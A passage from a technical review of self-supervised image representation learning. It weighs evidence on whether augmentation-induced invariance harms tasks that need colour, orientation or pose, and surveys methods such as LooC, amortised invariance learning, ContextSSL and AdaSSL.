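| 18 layers | Stronger colour jitter and the rest | 0.85 | 34.3% | 81.7% |

Among the 18-layer models, one with an MRR of 0.02 had a linear score of 70.9%, and one with an MRR of 0.83 had a score of 69.2%. Going from almost no equivariance to a high level therefore lowered the score by 1.7 points, far less than the seven-point gap between the two main models, which also differ in predictor size. Yet two models with MRRs of 0.83 and 0.85 had scores 35 points apart, so something other than the amount of equivariance must explain most of that difference.

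MRR also tests the encoder and predictor together, so a low value could mean that the encoder discarded colour or that the predictor could not use it. The experiments are therefore indirect evidence about what the encoder keeps. *UniJEPA* (Lanji, Liu and colleagues, 2026) has since combined this kind of prediction with predicting later video frames.

### Whether one vector is the problem

A single feature can't both stay fixed and change when the hue shifts. But a representation has hundreds or thousands of features, so some can change with hue while others stay fixed, and a classifier can give little weight to those it doesn't need. A trade-off would be inherent only if accuracy fell however the features were arranged.

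Lee and colleagues blame imposing invariance and equivariance on the same final representation. Their layer test supports a version of this, but the two losses don't act on the same vector even at layer 12, because MoCo-v3's loss uses the class token and SER's uses the patch tokens. They share the network that computes both. When the equivariance loss is applied at layer 3, nine later blocks can adapt the features for matching whole images, whereas at layer 12 every block has to serve both purposes. Competition for the network's later layers therefore explains the result better than competition for space in one vector.

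Experiments that do separate the demands within the output suggest the same conclusion. Dangovski and colleagues trained one half of the representation to ignore quarter turns and the other half to reveal them. Accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 91.3%, compared with 94.1% when they encouraged only sensitivity and 92.0% for plain SimCLR. LooC, which has separate output spaces, lost 1.8 points against its baseline on a hundred ImageNet classes when it retained both colour and rotation. AugSelf, which keeps everything in one shared vector, gained 1.4 points over the same baseline. Separate vectors are therefore neither necessary nor sufficient to avoid a loss of accuracy.

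STAR is the strongest evidence that the trade-off is not inherent. Its encoder had the highest equivariance score of the six methods and was still more accurate than SimCLR on STL10. The augmentation settings could also be recovered most accurately from STAR's encoder, so its high score did not come from ignoring the augmentations. CARE had almost the same equivariance score but was 5.4 points less accurate than SimCLR. How a method enforces equivariance therefore seems to matter more than how equivariant the encoder becomes.

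SER's own results are less decisive on this point. Moving its loss from layer 12 to layer 3 improved accuracy but reduced the rotation score at the final layer from 0.924 to 0.840. This was a better compromise overall, but it made the features that users would normally take from the encoder less equivariant.

The Image World Models results do not rule out a smaller loss, in which the information a classifier needs is present but harder for a linear probe to extract. This loss should be greatest when labels are few, but Lee and colleagues did not find it with AugSelf. With one labelled photograph for each of five plant diseases, AugSelf raised the accuracy of MoCo's frozen features from 65.73% to 71.80%. Colour helps to identify diseased leaves, so that task favours AugSelf, but accuracy also rose from 31.67% to 35.02% in the same kind of test on ordinary object classes.

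## Large-scale training and specialised image domains

A long training run on ImageNet repeats each of its 1.3 million photographs hundreds of times, and augmentations keep the repeats from being identical. A dataset of a hundred million photographs contains more real variation in lighting, colour and viewpoint, so artificial variation may be less necessary. The usual augmentations were designed for photographs, but in scientific and medical images, colour or orientation may carry the information a researcher wants.

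### Invariance and variety at scale

In 2024, Moutakanni and colleagues retrained DINOv2 under four settings. "Photometric" changes, such as colour jitter and greyscale, alter pixel values without moving anything.

| Setting | Photometric changes and flips | Crops |
|---|---|---|
| Original | drawn separately for each view | random position and scale |
| Shared | drawn once and applied to every view of the image | random position and scale |
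| Crop and resize | none | random position and scale |
| Crop only | none | random position, fixed scale |

In the shared setting, all views of a tomato might be mirrored and tinted blue, then given a different tint the next time the tomato appears in training. The colours still vary, but the loss doesn't reward the network for ignoring them. Comparing the original setting with the shared one therefore isolates the effect of rewarding invariance, and comparing the shared setting with crop and resize isolates the effect of variety.

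Sharing a tint across an image's views gives them something in common that other images lack, which should strengthen the colour shortcut that jitter normally blocks. This puts the shared setting at a disadvantage, so a good result there is stronger evidence that the network did not need the enforced invariance.

With enough training data, removing the enforced invariance reduced ImageNet accuracy only slightly, and even crops without resizing produced a strong model. The average similarity between augmented views of the same image fell only from 0.69 to 0.64. Most of the original model's invariance must therefore have come from something other than the photometric changes and flips, probably the crops and the photographs themselves. The two models may still keep different information about colour, since similarity barely reflects faint signals.

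The result may not carry over to simpler methods. Siméoni and colleagues describe how DINOv2 combines view matching with a second task, in which the student network estimates the teacher's features for hidden patches. The network can still learn from that task when the views are easy to match. SimCLR has no such task and might lose more. Moutakanni and colleagues also warn that limited compute can lead to very different conclusions about augmentations. Most experiments in earlier sections used small networks and datasets, so they may overstate how much recognition depends on the full list of augmentations.

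On images unlike everyday photographs, the effects were larger and went in both directions:

| Test images | Original | Alternative setting | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| CheXpert, chest X-rays | 83.3 | 85.6 (shared) | +2.3 |
| VinDr, radiology | 80.0 | 82.5 (crop only) | +2.5 |
| Traffic signs | 80.3 | 76.3 (crop and resize) | −4.0 |

The CheXpert comparison is the most informative because only the rewarded invariance changed. Hue jitter does not change a grey X-ray, so the relevant invariances are probably those to brightness, contrast and flips. Lung disease often appears as a change in brightness, and the heart normally lies to one side. The VinDr comparison is harder to interpret because it also removes the variety and the changes of scale.

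Traffic signs are a counterexample to the mismatch explanation. Their score fell by four points under crop-and-resize training, even though their colour and direction both matter and removing colour changes and flips should therefore have helped. Signs also appear in shade, glare and dusk, so a classifier benefits from features that tolerate changes in lighting. Crop-and-resize training removed one source of that tolerance and also reduced the variety of the training images. The mismatch may still have done some harm, but other effects of the augmentations outweighed it.

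### DINOv3 and the benchmarks that no longer show a cost

These results have not changed the standard recipe much. According to *Growing to See* (2026), the public recipe for training DINOv3 on ImageNet still uses colour jitter, greyscale, blur, solarisation and horizontal flips. Its large crops cover 32–100% of the image and its eight small crops cover 5–32%.

If the large DINOv3 model had the same kind of training, its scores show that these augmentations now matter little on some of the tasks used to demonstrate their harm. The table compares it with DINOv2 and Perception Encoder, a model trained on captioned images. All scores are percentages from Siméoni and colleagues.

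| Task | DINOv2 | DINOv3 | Perception Encoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flowers, species | 99.7 | 99.7 | 99.5 |
| Textures | 86.8 | 87.2 | 88.2 |
| Traffic signs | 78.2 | 87.5 | 94.8 |
| Logos | 52.9 | 86.0 | 93.2 |

Large encoders have reached 99.7% on flower recognition, where AugSelf gained almost 12 points with a small network in 2021, so there is little room left for improvement. These encoders may keep enough colour despite the augmentations, or they may recognise the species from shape and texture. The score is consistent with both explanations, so flower recognition is no longer a useful test of lost colour in models of this size.

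A gap remains on traffic signs and logos, which Siméoni and colleagues attribute to the lack of captions, since this makes it harder to learn what written characters mean. Flips could contribute, because mirroring changes written characters, but DINOv3 gained 33 points on logos over DINOv2 without any reported change to the augmentations. Better data and a larger model made more difference here than anyone has shown for flips.

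On dense tasks, DINOv3 improved on DINOv2 more in segmentation than in matching object parts. With ViT-L, the segmentation score on ADE20k rose from 48.8 to 54.9, and the part-matching score on SPair-71k rose from 57.0 to 61.2. With the smaller ViT-B, segmentation rose from 48.4 to 51.8, but part matching only from 57.1 to 57.2. If DINOv3 was still trained with flips, they did not prevent large gains in ordinary segmentation. The smaller gains in part matching are consistent with the left-right errors found in DINOv2, although matching parts is difficult for other reasons too.

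Siméoni and colleagues also tested each of the large model's 40 layers. Classification improved up to the last layer, while depth estimation, tracking and three-dimensional matching were best around layer 32. The last layers therefore seem to discard some geometric information in favour of recognition, much as projectors do, but the loss was slight.

### Satellite images

The same researchers trained a second seven-billion-parameter DINOv3 on 493 million satellite images. They reused the web model's hyperparameters and changed only the colour normalisation and training length. One test was to estimate tree height across France from frozen features. The satellite model's average error was 2.02 metres, compared with 2.17 for the web model and 2.42 for an earlier model trained on satellite images.

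Siméoni and colleagues explain the satellite model's lead partly by radiometric consistency, meaning that a given brightness should represent the same thing in every image. Brightness jitter encourages an encoder to ignore differences in brightness. The satellite model still gave the best result with a training recipe designed for photographs, though it might have done even better without jitter.

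*SatDINO* (2025) reports a more direct test, which varied the strength of DINO's augmentations on satellite images. The default and medium strengths worked best on both the training dataset and other classification tasks, so weakening augmentations designed for photographs brought no general benefit. The study also tested "temporal augmentations", which use images of the same place taken at different times. These made almost no difference on the training dataset but consistently lowered accuracy on the other tasks. Training the model to ignore the date might remove cues such as the season or the state of a field, which would make this a case of task mismatch, but these results alone do not establish the cause.

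The usual colour changes don't transfer directly to cameras that record more than three bands of light. According to *Rank-based Geographical Regularization* (2026), hue and saturation are not defined for more than three channels, so its default recipe varies only brightness and contrast. To better preserve the spectrum, *Self-supervised training for high-resolution close-range multispectral remote sensing imagery* (2026) omits colour jitter, greyscale and solarisation. It also changes brightness and contrast by at most 15% with a 30% chance, compared with the common setting of up to 40% with an 80% chance.

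### Electron microscopes and crystal orientation

Kazimi and Sandfeld (2026), in *Physics-Aligned Self-Supervised Learning for Scientific Imaging*, tested five methods on images where the physics of the instrument determines which alterations are realistic. They trained each method once with a photograph-style list of augmentations and once with a "physics-aligned" list, and kept the other settings the same. To build the second list, they asked two questions about each alteration:

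1. Does it correspond to a symmetry of the measurement, as when a sample could just as well have been rotated under the microscope?
2. Does it imitate a real variation in the instrument, such as detector noise or a tilted beam?

They excluded any alteration that met neither condition. The physics-aligned lists leave out horizontal flips and solarisation, and add changes in brightness and contrast and several kinds of noise.

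Each method trained on only 10,000 unlabelled images. One task was to sort electron microscope images into ten classes, such as nanowires, powders and fibres. The other was to predict a crystal's orientation from simulated diffraction patterns, which are arrangements of bright spots that depend on that orientation. Arrows in the table run from the photograph-style list to the physics-aligned one. VICRegL is a version of VICReg that also matches local features.

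| Method | Classes, fine-tuned | Classes, linear probe | Orientation error, fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|
| No pretraining | 66.6% | – | 10.01° |
| DINOv2 | 66.7% → 76.7% | 43.0% → 43.0% | 9.85° → 5.60° |
| SimCLR | 89.7% → 89.4% | 72.5% → 73.1% | 11.06° → 9.35° |
| VICRegL | 69.8% → 73.4% | 76.2% → 77.2% | 9.53° → 7.05° |
| I-JEPA | 72.3% → 73.4% | 41.1% → 41.0% | 11.49° → 10.72° |
| MAE | 67.3% → 79.1% | 57.0% → 58.6% | 1.86° → 1.75° |

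DINOv2's results are weaker evidence of mismatch than they first appear. Its orientation error fell by over 4°, far more than the variation between runs, but its frozen features performed about the same on the classification task. The physics-aligned list made DINOv2's weights easier to fine-tune without adding linearly readable class information to its features. Fine-tuning seems to have been unreliable here, because VICRegL scored lower after fine-tuning than with a linear probe on the same starting features. MAE's gain of almost 12 points is also uncertain, since its score with the photograph-style list had a standard deviation of 12.7 points across three runs.

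Another possible cause is dimensional collapse. On the diffraction patterns, a single direction held 97.5% of the variance in DINOv2's features after training with the photograph-style augmentation list, and 83.0% with the physics-aligned list. DINOv2 was designed for far larger datasets, and both lists left it close to collapse. The physics-aligned list may have helped by reducing this collapse, whether or not the photograph-style list taught the wrong invariances.

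One experiment with DINOv2 on the classification task, again with fine-tuning, changed the list of augmentations step by step. Its results make the role of mismatch more doubtful.

| Augmentations | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Photograph-style list | 66.7% |
| … plus brightness and contrast jitter | 77.3% |
| … plus quarter turns | 57.8% |
| … plus vertical flips | 31.3% |
| Physics-aligned list without quarter turns | 76.7% |
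| Physics-aligned list with quarter turns | 80.4% |
| … keeping solarisation | 72.8% |

Adding only brightness and contrast jitter to the photograph-style list gave the same improvement as the version of the physics-aligned list that omits quarter turns. This gain came from adding an augmentation, so it is not evidence that removing a harmful invariance helped. The solarisation result is better evidence, because keeping solarisation lowered performance by 7.6 points.

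Kazimi and Sandfeld attribute the damage from vertical flips to a conflict with the physics of the measurement. The quarter-turn result makes this hard to accept. A vertical flip is a horizontal flip followed by two quarter turns, so an encoder that ignores horizontal flips and quarter turns must also ignore vertical flips. If that invariance were the problem, adding quarter turns should have done at least as much damage. The accuracy of 31.3% is also less than half what a network reaches without pretraining, and not far above the roughly 22% that always naming the largest class would score. A failed training run is a more likely explanation than the loss of one useful factor.

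The case for mismatch is stronger in principle for crystal orientation, where a mirrored pattern represents a different orientation. But so does a pattern turned by 90°, and the physics-aligned list for diffraction patterns includes quarter turns. It is uncertain whether the main runs used them, because the main classification score for DINOv2 matches the version without quarter turns, although the list for that task also includes them. A transformation can be consistent with the measurement and still change the label. The two questions help the designer find realistic alterations, but the designer also has to check that each one leaves the label unchanged.

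### Filling in what is hidden

MAE's orientation error was below 2° with either list of augmentations, so the choice of method mattered more than the choice of augmentations. MAE is trained to fill in hidden patches. In a diffraction pattern, the crystal's orientation determines the position and brightness of every spot, so working out the orientation helps the network predict the missing spots. Kazimi and Sandfeld similarly suggest that reconstruction suits these patterns because every spot is informative.

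I-JEPA also trains on hidden regions but, like Image World Models, it predicts their features instead of their pixels. In this experiment, it was slightly worse than no pretraining at predicting orientation with either list, even though the standard method needs no colour changes or flips and is therefore an obvious candidate for avoiding mismatch.

Methods that don't train a model to match altered views still make other assumptions. In I-JEPA, the encoder helps define its own targets, so it can reduce the error by leaving out details that the surroundings don't predict. The size of the hidden blocks affects which details those are. MAE can't discard difficult details this way because its targets are fixed pixels, but it gives most weight to whatever varies most in brightness. This worked well for bright diffraction spots, but MAE's frozen features did much worse than SimCLR's and VICRegL's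 on the class labels. The 10,000 training images may also have been too few for I-JEPA to learn useful targets.

Researchers who study cells have turned to masked reconstruction for similar reasons. *Efficient Cell Painting Image Representation Learning via Cross-Well Aligned Masked Siamese Network* (2025) argues that DINO is less effective on images of stained cells because it depends on augmentations for natural images, and that MAE depends less on the choice of augmentations. It also notes that successful MAE models used extensive resources, with one using 256 high-end processors and one, possibly the same model, using 93 million cell images.

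### Stained cells, medical scans and galaxies

In fluorescence microscopy, each colour channel usually shows a different stain, and its brightness can indicate how much of a substance a cell contains. *IFC-SSL-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for images of cells flowing past a camera, leaves out colour jitter and solarisation for this reason. It uses the same augmentations for every method for a fair comparison, so its scores don't show whether leaving out colour jitter and solarisation helps.

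Preserving brightness information is not always the best choice. *Progress and new challenges in image-based profiling* (2025), a review, describes an experiment in which changing the brightness of each channel separately gave better results than changing all channels together. Separate changes alter the ratio between stains, the closest equivalent to a colour change in a photograph. This ratio can also vary between batches for technical reasons, so training a model to ignore it may be worth losing some biological signal.

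*Self-supervised Pretraining of Cell Segmentation Models* (2026) keeps a nearly standard list of DINO augmentations, including mirroring, brightness and contrast changes of up to 40%, and occasional solarisation. During fine-tuning, stronger alterations reduced accuracy, so the researchers varied brightness by only 5%. They also avoided flips at that stage, because flipping an image would have meant changing the correct answers too. The network predicts "flows", arrows at each pixel that lead towards the middle of its cell, which software uses to separate touching cells. Mirroring an image reverses the horizontal part of every arrow.

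Flows are an exception to the rule that flip training should harm segmentation only when labels distinguish left from right. On a round cell, the left and right edges are mirror images, but their flow arrows point in opposite directions. Unless the network can infer direction from position, it therefore needs dense features that change sign under a flip, even though every pixel's final label is "cell".

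Researchers have made similar adjustments for medical scans. Idris, Mohammed and Fanijo reported in *Stronger is not better* (2022) that the strong augmentations used in contrastive learning do not always improve medical image segmentation, and that other augmentations did better. *A generalizable 3D framework and model for self-supervised learning in medical imaging* (2025) adapts DINOv2 to 3D scans with a single brightness channel. These scans have no colour to alter, so the method varies contrast, shifts the brightness histogram and adds two kinds of noise, one of which imitates an artefact of magnetic resonance scanners. These augmentations are meant to make the features robust to differences between scanners and hospitals.

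For dental volumes, *Towards Generalist Intelligence in Dentistry* (2025) replaces the horizontal flip with its natural three-dimensional extension, flips along all three axes. One of these flips swaps the upper and lower jaws, and another swaps left and right. A model can find a tooth without making these distinctions, but it needs both to name the tooth in a dental record.

Invariance to rotation and flips is easier to justify for galaxies, because they appear at every angle in telescope images. *Self-Supervised Representation Learning for JWST Galaxy Images and Low Resolution Spectra* (2026) trains DINOv2 on James Webb Space Telescope images using rotation, horizontal and vertical flips, crops, and added sky noise scaled to the background measured in the same part of the survey. The crops have fixed widths of 72 pixels for large views and 36 for small ones, so a galaxy's scale stays the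 same within each crop size. This avoids training the encoder to ignore a galaxy's apparent size, as ordinary random resizing would.

Even this carefully chosen list suits some questions better than others. A galaxy's orientation on the sky matters little to an astronomer sorting galaxies by type. But a flip reverses the direction in which a spiral galaxy winds, and a rotation changes the direction in which a distant galaxy appears stretched, so astronomers studying these directions need the model to preserve them.

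## Letting the task choose its invariances

If fixed invariance harms performance on mismatched tasks, the remedy is to preserve information about colour, pose and other factors during training and choose which to ignore once the task is known. Testing this remedy also tests whether fixed invariance is the cause. If it is, results should improve most on tasks that need the preserved information, and the improvement should come from preserving it, not from extra augmentations or a larger network.

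### One encoder, several embedding spaces

*What Should Not Be Contrastive in Contrastive Learning* (Xiao, Wang and colleagues, 2020) introduces LooC (Leave-one-out Contrastive Learning), in which one shared encoder feeds several projectors, each with its own embedding space. One space is designed to be invariant to every augmentation, and each of the others to all but one.

Suppose the augmentations are colour changes and rotation. The training code makes four views of each photograph:

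1. The query has, say, a blue tint and a 90° turn.
2. Key 0 has a new tint and a new angle.
3. Key 1 has the query's tint and a new angle.
4. Key 2 has the query's angle and a new tint.

In the fully invariant space, the query has to match key 0. In the colour space, it has to match key 1 and reject keys 0 and 2, which show the same photograph in other tints, so the features must record the tint. The rotation space does the same with key 2. For n such augmentations, the loss is

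L = −1/(n+1) · { log [E₀₀ / (E₀₀ + N₀)] + Σᵢ log [Eᵢᵢ / (Σⱼ Eᵢⱼ + Nᵢ)] }.

Eᵢⱼ is exp(s/τ), where s is the similarity between the query and key j in space i and τ is the temperature. Nᵢ is the sum of the same quantity over other images. Here i runs from 1 to n and j from 0 to n. The shared encoder has to keep every factor because at least one projector needs it.

Xiao and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 on a hundred ImageNet classes and used linear probes to identify the object in an image and which of four rotations the image had.

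| Training | Rotation | Objects |
|---|---|---|
| MoCo | 61.1% | 81.0% |
| MoCo with random rotation | 43.3% | 79.4% |
| MoCo with the same rotation for both views | 45.5% | 78.1% |
| LooC with random rotation | 65.2% | 80.2% |

Adding rotation to MoCo's augmentations lowered rotation accuracy by 17.8 points. LooC avoided this drop and lost 0.8 points of object accuracy, as the diagnosis predicts. The third row is harder to reconcile with the diagnosis. Both views had the same angle, so the training loss did not reward the network for ignoring rotation, yet rotation accuracy recovered by only 2.2 points. Most of the drop therefore came from training on rotated photographs rather than from rewarding invariance. An encoder trained only on upright photographs may make rotation easy to detect because sideways pictures produce unusual features. LooC's high rotation accuracy may come more from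 being trained directly to tell angles apart than from removing an invariance.

The next table covers finer distinctions, between 1,010 species from the iNaturalist collection and between flower species with ten labelled examples each. The "all" rows add rotation and artificial texture changes to the usual augmentations.

| Training | Objects | iNaturalist species | Flowers |
|---|---|---|---|
| MoCo, usual augmentations | 81.0% | 36.2% | 77.3% |
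| MoCo, all | 77.9% | 39.5% | 81.1% |
| LooC, all | 78.5% | 41.7% | 81.4% |
| MoCo, all, several outputs joined | 80.8% | 43.4% | 80.5% |
| LooC, all, several outputs joined | 82.2% | 45.9% | 81.9% |

The best version of LooC beat the original MoCo by 9.7 points on iNaturalist, but MoCo gained 7.2 of those points when given the same augmentations and a similar set of joined outputs. On flowers, training MoCo to ignore two more factors raised accuracy by 3.8 points, and LooC's shared encoder added only another 0.3. When colour was the only factor with its own space, LooC scored 77.6%, against MoCo's 77.3%. If losing colour information were MoCo's main weakness on flowers, keeping it should have made a larger difference.

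### Invariance layer by layer

Zhang and Ma (2022), in *Rethinking the Augmentation Module in Contrastive Learning*, separate the invariances inside the encoder rather than after it, as LooC does. They divide a ResNet into four stages and apply a matching loss at the end of each. The views differ by random crops and colour jitter at every stage, with greyscale added at the second, blur at the third and flips at the fourth, so only the last stage has to be invariant to flips.

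Zhang and Ma also give the projector each view's augmentation settings along with its features. A projector that receives the strength of a colour change can correct for it, so the encoder need not discard as much colour information. To check this, they trained a classifier to predict the difference in colour-jitter strength between two views, in ten categories. Its accuracy on the encoder's features was 25.0% without the settings and 65.3% with them. On the projector's output it was 12.1%, close to the 10% expected from guessing.

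With SimSiam and a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, the full method raised accuracy from 89.9% to 92.3% on flowers and from 38.8% to 42.2% on birds. Gains were smaller on ImageNet, from 69.9% to 70.1%, and on car models, which come in many colours, from 50.5% to 51.9%. This pattern fits the task-mismatch explanation better than LooC's results do.

Accuracy also depends on how early in the network an invariance starts. Zhang and Ma added rotation to the augmentations for a smaller network. When only the last stage was trained to be invariant to rotation, accuracy was 66.2% on 100 ImageNet classes and 84.7% on flowers. When all four stages were, ImageNet accuracy fell to 60.9%, but flower accuracy only fell to 84.2%.

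By contrast, restricting colour jitter to the last stage lowered object accuracy from 67.1% to 64.5% and bird accuracy from 33.9% to 32.9%. If early colour invariance were destroying information needed to classify birds, bird accuracy should have risen. Without colour jitter, the earlier stages could probably use the colour-histogram shortcut.

### Learning the invariances with the classifier

Both methods give every task the same features and leave the classifier to weight them. *Amortised Invariance Learning for Contrastive Self-Supervision* (Chavhan, Gouk and colleagues, 2023) lets each task change the encoder's invariances. "Amortised" means that one pretraining run covers many possible sets of invariances.

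The encoder takes an image and a descriptor, a short list of numbers between 0 and 1 with one entry per augmentation or group of augmentations. In a ResNet, a hypernetwork turns the descriptor into the encoder's weights. In a vision transformer, the descriptor becomes an extra token.

1. For each training batch, the code picks a descriptor of zeros and ones.
2. It applies only the augmentations marked 1 and trains the encoder to match the resulting views.
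3. For a new task, the user freezes the network and trains a linear classifier on labelled images.
4. The same training adjusts the descriptor, which can now take values between 0 and 1.

A zero means that the encoder was not trained to be invariant to that augmentation. The encoder may still be invariant to it, because the loss does not require the encoder to record the factor that the augmentation changes.

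The main experiments use two groups of augmentations, spatial and appearance, much like Ericsson and Gouk's specialist models. The next table shows some of the results with a ResNet-50 trained on a hundred ImageNet classes. The first three rows give R² as a percentage, the next two give accuracy, and the last gives the average over all ten tasks tested. Chavhan and colleagues limited fine-tuning to about the time their own method took.

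| Task | MoCo | AugSelf | MoCo, fine-tuned | Amortised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 300W, facial landmarks | 85.5 | 77.3 | 87.7 | 90.0 |
| Leeds Sports Pose, body joints | 58.7 | 63.9 | 61.6 | 65.2 |
| CelebA, facial landmarks | 61.0 | 77.0 | 72.1 | 82.0 |
| Flowers | 82.4 | 85.7 | 80.4 | 81.3 |
| Birds | 32.2 | 37.0 | 40.1 | 41.4 |
| Average of ten tasks | 67.8 | 70.9 | 71.5 | 72.7 |

The descriptors learned for a SimCLR version, reported by Chavhan and colleagues, support the diagnosis. Those for classification tasks showed strong invariance, more spatial than appearance. Those for landmark and pose tasks showed weaker invariance, either balanced or leaning towards appearance. The method produced these differences without being given information about which tasks depended on position.

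The accuracy gains are harder to attribute to this choice. With SimCLR, the R² on 300W was 51.3% for the default encoder, 67.6% for one trained only on appearance augmentations and 87.1% for the amortised encoder. Choosing well between two kinds of invariance should bring a task close to the result of the better specialised encoder, or perhaps slightly above it. A lead of almost 20 points suggests that the unusual architecture or the varied training also helped. The main comparison doesn't include an amortised encoder with its descriptor fixed at the default, which would show how much they contributed. With MoCo, accuracy on flowers fell slightly, although the method allowed colour invariance to be reduced for that task.

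With a vision transformer trained on all of ImageNet, the method raised R² by 6 to 8 points on the landmark and pose tasks but left average accuracy on the seven classification tasks unchanged at 70.9%. Here it helped only on tasks that need position, where standard augmentations should do the most harm.

Learning a descriptor takes few labels because it has so few numbers. Chavhan and colleagues prove a bound on the error on new images in which the choice among |I| descriptors enters through the term

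3M √(ln(|I|/δ) / 2n),

where n is the number of labelled images, M is the largest possible loss and δ is the probability that the bound fails. With M = 1, δ = 0.05 and 1,000 labels, this term is about 0.12 for a single fixed descriptor and 0.17 for a choice of 32. The corresponding term for fine-tuning can grow exponentially with the network's depth. In practice, using 5% of the labels on 300W, the amortised encoder reached an R² of 49.2%, compared with 39.0% for MoCo and 38.2% for fine-tuned MoCo.

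### Choosing by example

ContextSSL, from Gupta and colleagues, changes its features without further training. The user shows it examples of a transformation, much like the worked examples in a language model's prompt. Each example is a triple (x, a, y), where x and y are two pictures of the same object and a describes the change from x to y.

1. An encoder turns both pictures into features, and the code attaches a to the features of x.
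2. A transformer processes the triples in order, so its output for each picture can depend on the earlier examples.
3. An InfoNCE loss trains the output for (x, a) to match the output for y and not those for the other pictures in the sequence. It applies at every context length.

The user controls the features by choosing what a contains. Suppose the two pictures of a car differ in both rotation and colour. If a contains only the rotation, the transformer can infer how far the car in y has turned but not the scene's new colour, so it can match y best by following rotation and ignoring colour. If a contains only the colour change, the reverse is true. The user can request invariance to the whole change by setting a to zero in every triple.

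Training this way allows two shortcuts. In the sequence, (x, a) comes just before y, so the transformer could copy (x, a) into its output for y and match the two without learning anything about the pictures. Gupta and colleagues prevent this by hiding (x, a) when the transformer computes y's output. The remaining context still differs between candidates, so the network could identify the right answer from, for example, the average of its context. To prevent this too, they hide earlier pairs at random, and hiding 90% of them worked best.

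The third problem is that the transformer can ignore a, which makes the features invariant to everything. An auxiliary predictor discourages this by estimating the pose and colours of y from x and a. This requires the encoder to record the pose and colours of x itself, not just respond to changes. Without the predictor, ContextSSL kept its classification accuracy but could not track rotation or colour.

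On 3DIEBench, a single trained model gave these R² scores as the context grew:

| Context length | 0 | 2 | 14 | 30 | 126 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rotation context: rotation | 0.734 | 0.740 | 0.743 | 0.743 | 0.744 |
| Rotation context: colour | 0.908 | 0.664 | 0.037 | 0.023 | 0.046 |
| Colour context: rotation | 0.735 | 0.614 | 0.389 | 0.345 | 0.344 |
| Colour context: colour | 0.908 | 0.981 | 0.985 | 0.986 | 0.986 |

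With no examples, the features contain both colour and rotation. Rotation examples reduce the R² for colour from 0.908 to 0.046 and leave the R² for rotation near 0.74. Colour examples reduce the R² for rotation from 0.735 to 0.344, which may be closer to a complete loss than it appears, because a rotation R² of 0.23 can mean that no information is left.

Suppression was less complete on CIFAR-10, with crops and blur as the two factors. Crop examples reduced the R² for blur from 0.920 to 0.624 at a context length of 14, but it rose to 0.694 by length 126. Gupta and colleagues explain that hiding 90% of the pairs in training leaves the model unprepared for long contexts.

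Classification accuracy on 3DIEBench was 80.4%, against 85.3% for SimCLR. Keeping the factors may not cause most of this gap, since SimCLR's accuracy fell to 81.0% when Gupta and colleagues gave it the same transformer and the full context.

The 80.4% is the same for both contexts and all context lengths, so it seems to describe the encoder's features before the context acts on them. ContextSSL can remove a factor on request, but these scores are not evidence that removing colour helps it classify objects. A supervised version is closer to an ordinary task. Gupta and colleagues added 10 to every class label when the context showed rotation, and accuracy under a colour context rose from 8.9% with no examples to 82.4% at context length 2. The examples helped because they indicated which numbering to use, not because they made the objects easier to recognise.

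Gupta and colleagues tested the method only on rendered objects and tiny photographs. Like SIE, it requires the exact settings of every change. The user also has to know which factors the task depends on, since the examples carry no information about its labels.

### Pairs that differ naturally

AdaSSL, described in *Self-Supervised Learning from Structural Invariance* (Zhang, Ghaemi and colleagues, 2026), removes the need for transformation settings. It trains on pairs of different pictures, such as two photographs of one person. If the person smiles in only one of them, ordinary matching encourages the encoder to ignore smiles. AdaSSL instead infers a short vector r from both pictures to represent what changed, and uses it to edit the first picture's features before comparing them with the second's. If r captures the change of expression, the encoder can record the smile and still match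 the pair.

An unrestricted r could copy the whole second picture, so the loss of the main version includes a price for the information in r:

L = L_match(t(f(x), r), f(x⁺)) + β · KL(q(r | x, x⁺) ‖ p(r | x)).

Here x and x⁺ are the two pictures and t is the editing network. The distribution q estimates r from both pictures, while p estimates it from the first alone. The penalty is large when r contains much that cannot be predicted from the first picture. A second version limits how many entries of r can be nonzero.

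On 3DIdent, a set of rendered teapots with ten known factors, a linear regressor predicted the factors from the projector's output. Its average R² was 0.34 when the network was trained with InfoNCE on augmented copies of one picture, and 0.82 when it was trained on pairs of pictures that shared some factors and differed in others. AdaSSL raised it to 0.93. Most of the improvement came from changing the pairs. In the new pairs, any given factor is often the same in both pictures, so recording it helps the network match them.

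The result was less favourable on photographs of celebrities. The next table gives F1 scores for predicting 40 facial attributes from the encoder's features. F1 combines the share of predicted attributes that are correct with the share of true attributes that the classifier finds.

| Training | Weak augmentations | Strong augmentations |
|---|---|---|
| One photograph, InfoNCE | 0.270 | 0.597 |
| Two photographs of a person, InfoNCE | 0.547 | 0.578 |
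| Two photographs of a person, AdaSSL | 0.578 | 0.601 |
| The same, with the true attribute differences as r | 0.682 | 0.678 |

Natural pairs replaced much, but not all, of what strong augmentation does. AdaSSL with weak augmentations scored below the ordinary method with strong ones, and AdaSSL's best score was only 0.004 above that method's. This lead depended on a third view, which Zhang and colleagues use to stop r from recording low-level differences such as a change of tint. Without it, AdaSSL scored 0.587 under strong augmentation. The last row shows that the features could contain much more information about faces if the network inferred r better.

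AdaSSL also kept motion information in videos of moving digits whose velocity changed at random. The R² for velocity rose from 0.11 with BYOL to 0.87 with AdaSSL in the projector's output, and from 0.88 to 0.92 in the encoder's features. Digit accuracy on the encoder's features rose from 90.4% to 93.8%. Because BYOL's encoder had already kept most of the velocity information, the gain in that information is far smaller for users who discard the projector.

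The method still needs someone to supply suitable pairs, which for the celebrity photographs meant knowing who was in each one. The sparse version also worked badly with BYOL, lowering the attribute score under weak augmentation from 0.547 to 0.452.

### Separate encoders for appearance and content

*Stylistic-STORM (ST-STORM)* (Ouattara, Duthon and colleagues, 2026) uses a separate encoder to preserve information about appearance. It is designed for tasks such as judging the weather from a road photograph, where haze and reflections are the evidence.

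During training, a generator redraws one photograph with the appearance of another. The content encoder learns to match the original to its redrawn versions, and so to ignore the change in appearance. The style encoder summarises appearance, from fine texture to the overall look, as a set of vectors that the generator needs to redraw the photograph. A second network, trained to distinguish generated images from real ones, helps train the generator to produce realistic results. In a further task called Style-JEPA, the model predicts hidden style vectors from the visible ones, which favours regular features of rain or fog over the position of each drop.

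Ouattara and colleagues froze the encoders and trained classifiers on 10% of the labels for the weather task and on 9,000 labelled images for melanoma, a skin cancer.

| Encoder | Weather, average F1 | Melanoma, F1 |
|---|---|---|
| ST-STORM, style | 0.971 | 0.943 |
| ST-STORM, content | 0.885 | 0.915 |
| MoCo-v3 | 0.915 | 0.926 |
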